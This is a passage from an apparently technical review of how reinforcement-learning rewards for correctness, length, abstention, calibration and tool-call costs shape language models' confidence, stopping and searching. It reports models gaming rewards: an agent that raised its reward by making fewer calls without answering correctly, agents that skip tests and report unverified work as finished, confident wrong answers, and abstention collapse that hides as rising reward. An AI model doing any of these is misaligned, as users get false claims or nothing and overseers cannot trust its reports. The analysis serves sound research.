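These correctness-only runs had no reported fall in accuracy as the reasoning got shorter. The Qwen3 comparison is more informative than the moderation and forecasting runs because it used the same starting model and training questions with and without a length penalty. Accuracy rose slightly in the run without the penalty and fell in both runs with one. The ACOER experiments showed the same pattern. Answers can get shorter without a penalty on effort, but such a penalty is the best-supported cause of answers that are both shorter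 and less often right. The size of the penalty doesn't predict the loss of accuracy well, since the MultiArith scores fell at a penalty that should not have affected them.

Mule and colleagues did not measure confidence. Liu and colleagues found that the probability the model assigned to its chosen label was usually close to 0 or 1. They did not report how those probabilities changed as the explanations got shorter, so the results don't link shorter reasoning to greater certainty.

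### How much length is redundant

Some of the shortening in these experiments did no visible harm. Qwen3-4B trained with the Kimi rule lost 18 points on AIME 2024, but on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, its answers shrank from 6,858 tokens to 1,300 and its accuracy stayed at 37.2%. On MMLU-Pro, another knowledge test, it used 69% fewer tokens and lost 1.6 points. However, training for correctness alone raised the SuperGPQA score to 41.0% with 4,143 tokens, so the length penalty may have prevented an improvement even as it removed redundant text.

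Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models with low, medium and high effort settings. They cut off each high-effort attempt at the token count where a low- or medium-effort attempt at the same question had finished, and recorded its leading answer at that point. The low- and medium-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the answers from the cut-off attempts.

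At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, lower effort did better mostly because it finished sooner. When both attempts were still unfinished, the differences were smaller, and sometimes favored high effort. High effort could also be more accurate if it had time to finish. Lower effort therefore suits a user with a tight deadline, but may give a worse answer to one who can wait.

Carlon and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-14B's attempts on 500 MMLU-Pro questions at several token limits. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192 and 76.8% with no limit. Because they stopped the same attempts at different points, differences in question difficulty can't explain the gains. Reasoning improved accuracy, but there was almost no gain beyond 8,192 tokens.

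An instruction to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early had a modest benefit. It reduced the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at the 512-token limit from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens the gain was about one point, which could be chance. These comparisons of instructions and settings on finished models show that shorter reasoning can be useful, but not that training with a length penalty will produce useful short reasoning.

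This study did measure a form of confidence, the probability the model gave to each answer option. When an early answer was wrong, the model had often given it most of the probability.

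## Why the wrong answer sounds certain

A high effort price can explain why a policy stops early, but not why it presents its guess as certain. The certainty depends on how the reward treats confidence, a word that covers several different things:

- The tone of an answer is how much doubt its wording carries. "The answer is 12" carries none, and "perhaps 12" carries some.
- A stated probability is a number the model writes about its own answer, such as "20% sure".
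- The internal probability is the one the model computes for each token before writing it. Users don't normally see it.

The confidence a model states and the probability it assigns to an answer's tokens can disagree about the same answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then asked the trained model how sure it was of its answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's stated confidence picked out the right one 50% of the time, no better than chance. The token probability picked it out 72% of the time.

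Both measures were far too high on average. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, and its stated probabilities had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.37. At that accuracy, stating a probability of 100% for every answer would give the same error.

### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

A right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to "The answer is 12" and "perhaps 12, but I would give it one chance in five". Training therefore doesn't push the model to match its wording or stated probability to its chance of being right, and the model keeps its existing habits, which often lean towards certainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

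A penalty on effort may add to this, because hedging takes tokens. If every answer in a group is wrong and the hedged ones are longer, GRPO makes hedging less likely, however small the penalty.

The internal probability doesn't appear in the reward either, yet training changes it. Suppose that, on a model's evidence, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model gives each answer in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives A, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the internal probability of A towards 100%, while A's chance of being right stays at 60%. *SanSi* (2026) makes the general point that the expected value of a 1-or-0 reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

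*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows this change in a toy task, where models bet on one of two tools after the usual one fails. Before reinforcement learning, the models divided their bets almost exactly as an ideal observer would divide its beliefs. Afterwards, they moved towards the best single decision. Their choices improved, but the size of a bet no longer showed how uncertain the model was.

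A similar loss appears when a model chooses its next step. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for more information or admit that it could not help. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own words. Before training, right decisions tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones. After GRPO training on the decisions, wrong ones often had low perplexity too, and a summary measure of this problem rose from 34.5% to 70.2%.

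The introduction to that paper describes the figure as the share of decisions that were wrong but made with low uncertainty. The formula in its results section instead measures the overlap between the perplexity distributions of right and wrong decisions. The increase means that perplexity became much worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones, not that 70% of the decisions were confidently wrong.

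Accuracy still rose in that run, from 69.4% to 72.5%. The rate of unsupported tool calls fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but the rate of false direct answers rose from 17.1% to 24.8%. The reward may have encouraged false direct answers, because when the right step was a tool call, answering directly earned partial credit, and more of it than asking the user. Zhou and colleagues then scaled the credit for each decision by how far the perplexity of wrong decisions exceeded that of right ones. The overlap returned to 35.3%, false direct answers fell to 5.1%, and accuracy reached 80.8%.

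### Why "I don't know" disappears

Most scoring gives a policy no reason to decline to answer, even when declining would avoid a false claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and a blank scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Specific guesses also do better than vague ones, because an exam that asks for a date gives credit for "September 30" but not for "sometime in autumn".

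The argument applies to benchmarks as well as training. If one model always signals its doubt correctly, and a copy of it guesses whenever the first would decline, the copy scores higher on any test of this kind. Developers who choose between models by such scores will therefore prefer the one that guesses, even if they never trained it to.

GRPO also discourages abstention. When every answer in a group is either wrong or "I don't know", they all score zero and the group produces no update. When the group contains a right answer, "I don't know" scores below the group average and becomes less likely. Training can therefore make abstention more likely only by chance or through its effect on length.

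The fall in "I don't know" answers mentioned earlier, from 18.75% to 3.65%, comes from *BAPO* (January 2026), which compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained to search for answers. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25% on a test of only 80 questions. The original model gave 33 right answers, 32 wrong ones and 15 abstentions, and the trained one gave about 41, 36 and 3. The trained model gave more right answers and more wrong ones because it answered questions that the original had declined.

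Asking a model to be careful doesn't reliably restore abstention. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on arithmetic, medical and graduate-level science questions. The prompts allowed "I don't know" and in some conditions announced a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On the arithmetic questions, raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 hardly changed their behaviour.

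### Making a wrong answer cost more than silence

The usual repair is a ternary reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −w for a wrong answer. A policy that answers earns p − (1 − p)w on average, which exceeds zero only when

p > w / (1 + w).

With w = 1 the policy should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With w = 4 it needs an 80% chance of being right, and with w = 20 about 95%. Developers can therefore set w by deciding how sure a system should be before it answers.

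Mohamadi and colleagues call training with this reward Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, varying only the penalty w. With no penalty, about 15% of the final model's answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With w at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. Those models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to some extent which puzzles they could solve. With w at 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

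A model that abstains can also be asked again. Asking the model trained with w = 1 again after each abstention raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it had evidently declined many puzzles that it could solve on another try.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward with w = 1 on factual questions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the CRAG benchmark, with access to retrieved documents.

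| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right +1, anything else −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Right +1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The ternary reward halved wrong answers compared with the two-value reward, but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward declined to answer 84.5% of the time, while the two-value model was wrong on nearly all of them.

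The reward works within a GRPO group because an abstention scores zero, which is above the group's average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore makes abstention more common on questions the policy usually gets wrong and less common on the others. If an abstention instead scores −0.5, the policy should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 25%. At +0.5, it should answer only when that chance exceeds 75%. Wei and colleagues measured abstention rates of 15.4% at −0.5, 24.0% at zero, and 33.7% at +0.5.

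Accuracy can fall more on harder tests. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps, the two-value model was right 26.1% of the time and the ternary model 15.0%. The ternary model gave far fewer wrong answers, 15.9% against 73.7%, which is the tradeoff the reward encourages. But a user who could easily check the answers might prefer the two-value model's guesses.

A direct bonus for abstaining is riskier. *BAPO* tested a bonus of 0.5 for "I don't know" in any group of attempts without a right answer. If every attempt in a group abstains, each earns 0.5, which is more than the model earns on average by working through a question it solves 40% of the time. The model learned to fall back on "I don't know", and its accuracy improved less than under the plain reward.

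The BAPO method keeps the bonus but limits when it applies. Early in training, the bonus is off unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses, so the model first learns to solve problems. Once validation accuracy stops improving, the bonus applies only to questions on which the model's attempts give few different answers, because varied answers suggest that the model is still exploring.

### When abstention takes over

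*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) shows that a ternary reward can make a model abstain even on questions it answers well. The paper identifies three conditions for this collapse: answering every question must lose points on average, the same limited set of parameters must control the choice to answer across questions, and abstention must be an action the policy takes during training.

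Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. The rewards from easy questions should reverse this, but their effect weakens as the model answers less often. If the model answers with probability a, the size of the update to its choice of whether to answer is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, because training then includes few samples of the reward for answering.

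A KL penalty for drifting from the starting model may not prevent the collapse. The same factor multiplies the penalty's pull, so both forces weaken together.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of trivia questions that the model could and could not answer. They followed 500 questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, although the model could still answer them correctly. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000.

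A model with seven billion parameters collapsed as quickly, answered nearly nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the questions. Someone reading the usual training log would see little sign of any of this. When a policy has been losing points by answering every question, its average reward rises steadily towards zero as it stops answering, which looks like improvement.

GRPO also changes the effective penalty for wrong answers. When abstention is so common that a group of 16 contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever w is. The policy then learns to answer when its chance of being right exceeds 50%, as if w were 1. If developers set w to 4.5 to require 82% certainty, training would still encourage answers that are between 50% and 82% likely to be right, even though those answers lose reward on average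 at that penalty.

These results seem to conflict with *TruthRL*, where abstention stayed at a useful level. Che and colleagues point out that *TruthRL* used w = 1, so the change in effective penalty made no difference, and that its training questions may have been easy enough to make answering every question worthwhile. The test figures for Llama with retrieval are consistent with the second explanation, since it got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retrieval started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on the same test, and still answered about a third of the questions after training.

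The Reinforced Hesitation runs are mixed evidence too. At w = 20, the model abstained on every question, which looks like this collapse. At w = 10, the model kept answering, although answering every question would also have lost points, even with the accuracy of the model trained without a penalty. The conditions seem to make a collapse possible but not certain. Che and colleagues also gave their models a dedicated first token for answering or refusing, and have not tested refusals written as ordinary text.

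Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developers apply the threshold only at deployment. In their tests, the confidence came from a small probe that read the model's internal state, so they did not show that the model could state its confidence in words.

### Rewarding an honest number

Damani and colleagues trained a model to do that. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), asks the model to write an answer and a probability q that it is right. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

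R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated with complete certainty earns 1, and a wrong one loses 1. With q at 0.20, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one loses only 0.04.

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is highest when q equals p. At that point the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), and the whole reward averages

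p − p(1 − p) = p².

An immediate guess in the running example therefore earns 0.04 on average if the policy reports its actual 20% chance of being correct. If it reports certainty, it earns 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. This is the first of these examples in which false certainty itself lowers the reward.

Since p² rises with p, the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This depends on the correctness term. With the Brier score alone, a calibrated policy's expected score is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get a perfect score. On the slow-starting question, a guess would score −0.16 and the four-thousand-token attempt −0.24, so working on the question would lower the score even without a token penalty.

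Some other scoring rules fail the same way when combined with correctness. Under a logarithmic score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, earns about −0.07 in total on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules with suitable bounds, including the Brier score.

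The models were trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and also tested on six other sets of questions. Two thirds of the training questions were missing one or both of the needed paragraphs.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tests | HotpotQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
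| RLCR, told to skip the analysis of its doubt | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It worked much less well on unfamiliar questions, where the error was still large at 0.21. Before training, the model's calibration error was 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the other tests. Correctness-only training reduced the error on HotpotQA, but mainly because more of the confident answers became right. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed and the error grew.

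An effort price could undo some of this gain, because most of RLCR's extra tokens go on analysing its own doubt. Putting the HotpotQA results into the reward gives about 0.41 with the analysis and 0.39 without it, a gain of roughly 0.024 for 136 tokens. At a price above about 0.18 per thousand tokens, the reward would favour skipping the analysis. (The published Brier scores are rounded, so the true figure could be well above or below that.)

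### An honest policy can still stop too soon

Ternary rewards and RLCR change what the policy outputs when it stops. They also change how much reward it gains by working, which moves the break-even price. The table uses the slow-starting question again and assumes that the policy can use only its average accuracy at each length and cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. The cost applies to every attempt.

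| Reward | Best response with no work | What it earns | 4,000 tokens of work, before cost | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | A guess, with no reason to hedge | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ternary, w = 1 | "I don't know" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| RLCR | A guess labelled 20% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Honest confidence therefore doesn't prevent early stopping, and in this example it makes early stopping worthwhile at a lower token penalty. At a penalty of 0.09 per thousand tokens, a policy trained on correctness alone would work out the answer, while one trained with RLCR would guess and say so. The user no longer gets a false claim of certainty, but also doesn't get an answer the policy could have worked out.

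Under the ternary reward, an attempt of eight thousand tokens also breaks even at a price of 0.05, and below that price it earns more than the shorter attempt. As the price rises past 0.05, the best policy therefore switches directly from being right 70% of the time to declining every time. Without the option to abstain, the same penalty for wrong answers had raised the break-even price to 0.20. Abstention lowers it to 0.05 because the alternative to working now earns zero, instead of losing 0.60 on a guess.

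A heavier penalty w for wrong answers makes abstaining still more attractive. The break-even effort penalty on this question is highest, at 0.125, when w is 0.25, where guessing and abstaining earn the same. It falls to 0.10 at w = 0.5 and to 0.0125 at w = 2. Developers who raise w to discourage bluffing therefore also need to lower the effort penalty. An effort penalty also makes it more likely that answering everything loses points on average, which is one of the conditions for collapse.

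For RLCR, the effect depends on how hard the question is. When work raises the chance of a right answer from p0 to pT, the gain in expected reward is

pT² − p0² = (pT − p0)(pT + p0).

The gain under plain correctness is pT − p0, so RLCR multiplies the break-even penalty for that length by the sum of the two chances, pT + p0. On the slow-starting question, the sum is 0.80. If work raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90%, the sum is 1.4, and the break-even penalty is higher under RLCR than under plain correctness. If work raises the chance from 2% to 10%, the sum is 0.12, and a very small penalty is enough to make the policy stop early.

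Che and colleagues find a related weakness in weighting correctness and the Brier score equally. When a policy has a 0% chance of being right and reports it honestly, the reward gives it no incentive to become more accurate, because the slope of p² is zero there. They recommend giving correctness more weight. At twice the weight, a calibrated policy earns p + p², and the break-even price rises to 0.18, close to the 0.20 that correctness alone would give at that weight.

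Knowing which attempts are going well affects the break-even price more than the choice of reward does. In the earlier variation, where the policy can recognize the promising half of its attempts after two thousand tokens, the break-even price is about 0.13 under both the ternary reward and plain correctness, and 0.14 under RLCR. Confidence that tracks individual attempts therefore helps a policy avoid stopping too soon, while confidence that accurately reports only the average across attempts does not.

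### Letting confidence decide when to stop

Many systems save tokens by using the model's confidence to decide when to stop. Some stop the reasoning when the model's confidence in its current answer passes a threshold. Others sample several attempts and stop when enough of them agree. Both methods save work on easy questions, but they stop too soon if the model is confidently wrong.

A rule that stops at a confidence threshold can still work when a model is overconfident, as long as right answers usually have higher confidence than wrong ones. Developers can then raise the threshold until the answers that pass are accurate enough. For the correctness-trained HotpotQA model, this would work to some extent with internal probabilities. It would not work with stated probabilities, because they ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance. Even internal probabilities can mislead, because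 the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, and the tokens that repeat it afterwards have probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is right.

A model's written account of its beliefs can help prevent early stopping, within limits. The agents in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) had to list the answers that still seemed possible. On a task called Pro-Worlds, most of the base agent's early answers came while its list still named several candidates, so a rule requiring a single candidate would have made it continue. But the agents also gave wrong answers after seeing enough evidence to settle the question. In 71–97% of those cases, the list had already excluded the true answer, and the same rule would not have prevented the mistake.

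Agreement between attempts is not good evidence of a right answer when the attempts share a mistake, as they did on the 21 questions where Mehta and Datta's agent mostly agreed and was mostly wrong. If a policy gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time, three attempts will all give that wrong answer 21.6% of the time and all give the right one 0.8% of the time. So when all three agree, they are wrong about 96% of the time, and requiring more attempts to agree raises that figure.

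Training on correctness alone makes agreement among a model's responses a less reliable sign that the answer is right, because it concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. Wei and colleagues took majority votes over increasing numbers of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before this training, adding votes reduced wrong answers and increased both right answers and abstentions. After accuracy-only training, voting reduced wrong answers only a little, and the model almost never abstained. With many votes, some of the trained models gave more wrong answers than the original model.

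A confidence rule can also distort training if developers leave it on while penalising token use. With a penalty of 0.11 on the slow-starting question, a policy that shows high confidence from the start triggers the rule and gets an average reward of 0.20, while one that shows its doubt and works for four thousand tokens gets 0.16. Under a plain correctness reward, training would then favour early confidence whether or not the answer was right.

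RLCR gives stopping rules better probabilities to use. Its stated probabilities picked out the right answer 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other tests, and votes weighted by them were more accurate than simple majority votes. But *OS-Pruner* proved that even a correct probability is not enough to decide when to stop, because it describes only the current answer.

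## Agents that pay for each search, test or tool call

In the earlier experiments, the reward mostly penalized models for the amount of reasoning they did. A reward can also penalize an agent for gathering outside evidence, such as by searching the web, opening a file or testing its code. Skipping that evidence makes a right answer less likely, and it can also mean the agent never sees the one fact that would have shown its answer was wrong.

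Suppose a coding agent's patches are correct half the time, and a test passes every correct patch and fails 80% of the wrong ones. Over a hundred tasks, the test would expose 40 of the 50 wrong patches. If the agent skips the test, its transcript will contain no evidence that those 40 are wrong, and it can report all hundred tasks as finished. Thinking for longer might catch some of the bugs, but it might also repeat the misunderstanding that caused them.

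Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, built a task with a hidden error of this kind. To change a protected file, an agent must first read an access-control file and request access. If it doesn't, the change has no effect, but the system still reports success. The untrained model never read the access-control file, so training had no successful attempts to reinforce, and every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success. A single demonstration of the right procedure raised success on new tasks to 100%. A high penalty for effort could cause a similar problem by making checks so rare that training no longer includes attempts where they help.

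### When a search is worth its price

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies agents that choose between gathering more evidence and answering. A wrong answer earns 0. The reward for a right answer starts at 1 and is multiplied by a discount γ each time the agent gathers evidence, so a right answer after t such steps earns γ^t.

In their question-answering task, the agent can search a document collection once before it answers. It should do so when

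γ · p(after retrieval) ≥ p(direct),

where the two probabilities are its chances of being right with and without the search.

Suppose retrieval multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ = 0.7, and an agent is right 80% of the time with retrieval and 30% of the time without it. Retrieving earns 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on average and answering at once earns 0.30, so the agent should retrieve. But if it believes it has a 60% chance of being right without retrieval, it expects to earn 0.60 by answering at once, so it answers without retrieving. Its average reward is then 0.26 lower, and its answers are wrong 70% of the time instead of 20%.

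The penalty for retrieval in this example is small enough to make retrieval worthwhile, so the early stop comes entirely from overconfidence. Retrieval is worthwhile for any γ above 0.375 at the agent's true accuracy, but only for γ above 0.75 at its own estimated accuracy. When γ is between those values, the agent answers too soon even though searching has the higher expected reward.

Reinforcement learning could correct part of this mistake, because answering immediately would earn 0.30 in training regardless of what the agent believed. Learning which questions need a search is harder. Ding and colleagues expect a model trained for a long time on one set of questions to memorize facts from it before it learns to judge its own knowledge.

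The first experiment tested whether a model could follow a stopping rule at all. It used a version of Pandora's box, a classic problem about deciding which boxes to open when each opening reduces the payoff. In this version, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent knows each box's chance of holding it. Each check multiplies the final reward by γ. Suppose the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 0.8. Choosing the most likely box without checking earns 0.50 on average. If the agent checks that box first, it finds the prize half the time and earns 0.80. Otherwise, a second check shows which of the other two boxes holds the prize, and the agent earns 0.64. The average is 0.72, so checking is better.

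The paper summarizes the best policy as choosing a box once its chance exceeds γ, and otherwise checking the likeliest one. This rule is exact for two boxes, but with three it can lead to too much checking. If the chances are 40%, 30% and 30% and γ is 0.5, checking as the rule prescribes earns 0.35 on average, while choosing at once earns 0.40.

Qwen3-8B matched the optimal policy on 94% of 100 such problems when the prompt gave it the probabilities and it could reason before acting. Its average reward was 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the optimal policy. It matched on only 20% when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first, and on 23% when it could reason but lacked the probabilities it needed.

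### Giving the agent calibrated probabilities

Real tasks don't come with such probabilities, so Ding and colleagues estimated them and put the estimates in the prompt. For question answering, they asked the model how sure it was and corrected its stated confidence using its past record. The correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. Since the model was right only about 23% of the time without retrieval, most of the original gap must have been overconfidence.

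They tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions about obscure facts, with γ drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65.

| Method | Questions with a search | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Same, with calibrated probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

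Each search deducts between 35% and 90% of the value of a right answer, so an agent that never searched would get a higher reward than one that always did, despite being wrong 77% of the time. Calibrated probabilities raised the reward only slightly, but they made the agent search more when the deduction was small and less when it was large. Without them, the model tended to answer whenever it had a plausible candidate.

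The second task, file reading, does include reinforcement learning. The agent must write code that loads a data file and answers a question about it. It doesn't know the file's separator, its quotation mark or how many header rows to skip. It can run a test that reveals one of these, or run its code and see what happens. Each test multiplies the reward by a discount between 0.5 and 1. Each run of the code lowers the reward as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four tests would, depending on the task. A small separate model estimates the format from the file's name.

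| Training | Estimates in prompt | Tests | Code runs | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| None | Yes | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did not guess early here. It ran a test before its first attempt at the code on every task, even when running the code was the cheaper way to find out. The agent trained with the estimates changed its approach with the prices, and its reward was 3.5% higher. Both agents had seen the same link between file names and formats in training, but the ordinary one did not learn to use it.

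Guessing did not become dominant in this task, perhaps because the agent can recover from a wrong guess. If it guesses the format wrong, running the code usually produces an error or strange output, and the agent can try again. In question answering, a wrong guess ends the attempt with no sign of the mistake.

### Agents that keep searching

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by searching long after it has stopped helping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents two-step factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could make fail. When it failed, each result was a paragraph from another question. The agents could take up to eight actions, and the researchers asked the agents, on a copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful.

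The seven agents recognized 97–100% of a failing tool's results as useless, but most of them kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The smaller open models also did worse when they kept searching. After five useless results, they were right 15–17% of the time if they answered at that point, but reached a right answer at most 7% of the time if they searched further. Stopping would have been better even if searches were free.

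Zhang and colleagues then tried telling the agents more:

- Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop too early. On questions where the tool recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.
- A stated limit on actions made the smaller models wait for the limit. When the researchers doubled it from eight to sixteen, the models roughly doubled their calls to a failing tool and were right no more often.
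- A stated price of 0.05 per call, against 1 for a right answer, left the smaller models answering at the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 did answer almost every question, but whether it stopped had little to do with what it had found.

Stopping followed the evidence in every model only when the surrounding software enforced it. After five useless results in a row, the software removed every option except answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over working and failing tools.

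*Calibrate-Then-Act* found that a model given the right numbers used them well. The apparent conflict with these results may come from differences in what the models were told. Ding and colleagues supplied the chances of success that the decision depends on, while Zhang and colleagues supplied a price, a rule or a count of useless results. Reasoning before acting may also matter, since most of the open models in the search experiment ran without it. But even with reasoning switched on, the search agents sometimes stopped early regardless of the evidence.

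Rewarding only correctness encourages an agent to search too much, because a search might help and never lowers the reward. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search agent trained this way had almost stopped answering without a search by step 50. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. Developers therefore have a good reason to penalize calls.

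### Fewer calls for the same answer

*OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely cited way to penalize tool calls. It multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that falls as the number of calls rises, so a wrong answer earns zero however few calls the agent made. Wang, Qian and colleagues also tried adding a reward for fewer calls to the correctness reward. They report in a footnote, without figures, that the agent then increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. This is the failure we would expect from adding the two rewards.

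In one version of the method, with up to four searches allowed, the factor is

cos(mπ / (2m + 4)),

where m is the number of searches. A right answer earns 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. The table compares the method with earlier training that had no charge for calls. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network to estimate rewards, instead of GRPO's group average.

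| Model and test | No charge: accuracy, calls | Charge, with PPO | Charge, with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 40.3%, 1.74 | 35.5%, 1.01 | 44.4%, 1.01 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 27.9%, 1.72 | 26.0%, 1.03 | 36.5%, 1.39 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 44.9%, 3.28 | 44.6%, 1.04 | 44.4%, 0.99 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 38.0%, 3.74 | 38.3%, 1.46 | 36.6%, 1.01 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 26.7%, 2.0 | n/a | 20.0%, 0.6 |

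The first version of the paper claims up to 73.1% fewer calls at comparable accuracy, which is the 7B result on HotpotQA with GRPO. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, a later version, claims up to 68.3% fewer in its abstract, which is the result on Natural Questions with PPO.

The break-even calculation shows that the 7B model lost so little accuracy because the discount removed searches that added almost nothing. On Natural Questions, a model trained to answer without searching was right 27% of the time, and one search raised that to about 45%. After the discount, the expected reward with one search was about 0.39, well above the 0.27 expected without searching. A second search would have had to raise accuracy to nearly 55% to increase the expected reward further, but even the agent trained without the discount, which made more than three searches,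 reached only 45%.

The other results are less favourable. With PPO, the 3B model lost nearly five points on Natural Questions. Its gains with GRPO are hard to interpret because the agent whose reward ignored tool calls was trained with PPO, and that difference could account for them. The researchers had also added an instruction to search only when necessary. On AIME 2024, where the tool ran code, accuracy fell by a quarter, although Wang and colleagues call those results preliminary and the test has only 30 problems. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also reports that the OTC reward lowers accuracy on a 1.5B model, but it compared the two methods under different limits on calls.

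Wang and colleagues also measure tool productivity, the number of correct answers per tool call. On AIME 2024 it rose from 13.4 to 33.3 while accuracy fell. A developer who chose models by this measure would pick the less accurate one, much as a reward that penalises tool calls too heavily favours less accurate models.

The GRPO version measures each attempt against the fewest calls that any right answer to the same question has used. This standard can penalize necessary searches. If one attempt guesses right without searching, the standard drops to zero, and a right answer that took two searches earns 0.71 when it might otherwise have earned 1. The researchers kept this minimum between passes through the questions, so a single lucky guess could affect later passes too. *CARE-PO* (2026) raises the related concern that the standard moves as the policy changes.

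### One price for every question

Tang and colleagues tested a simpler design, a fixed penalty on searches. The agent searched far less and started to avoid searches it needed. Its accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

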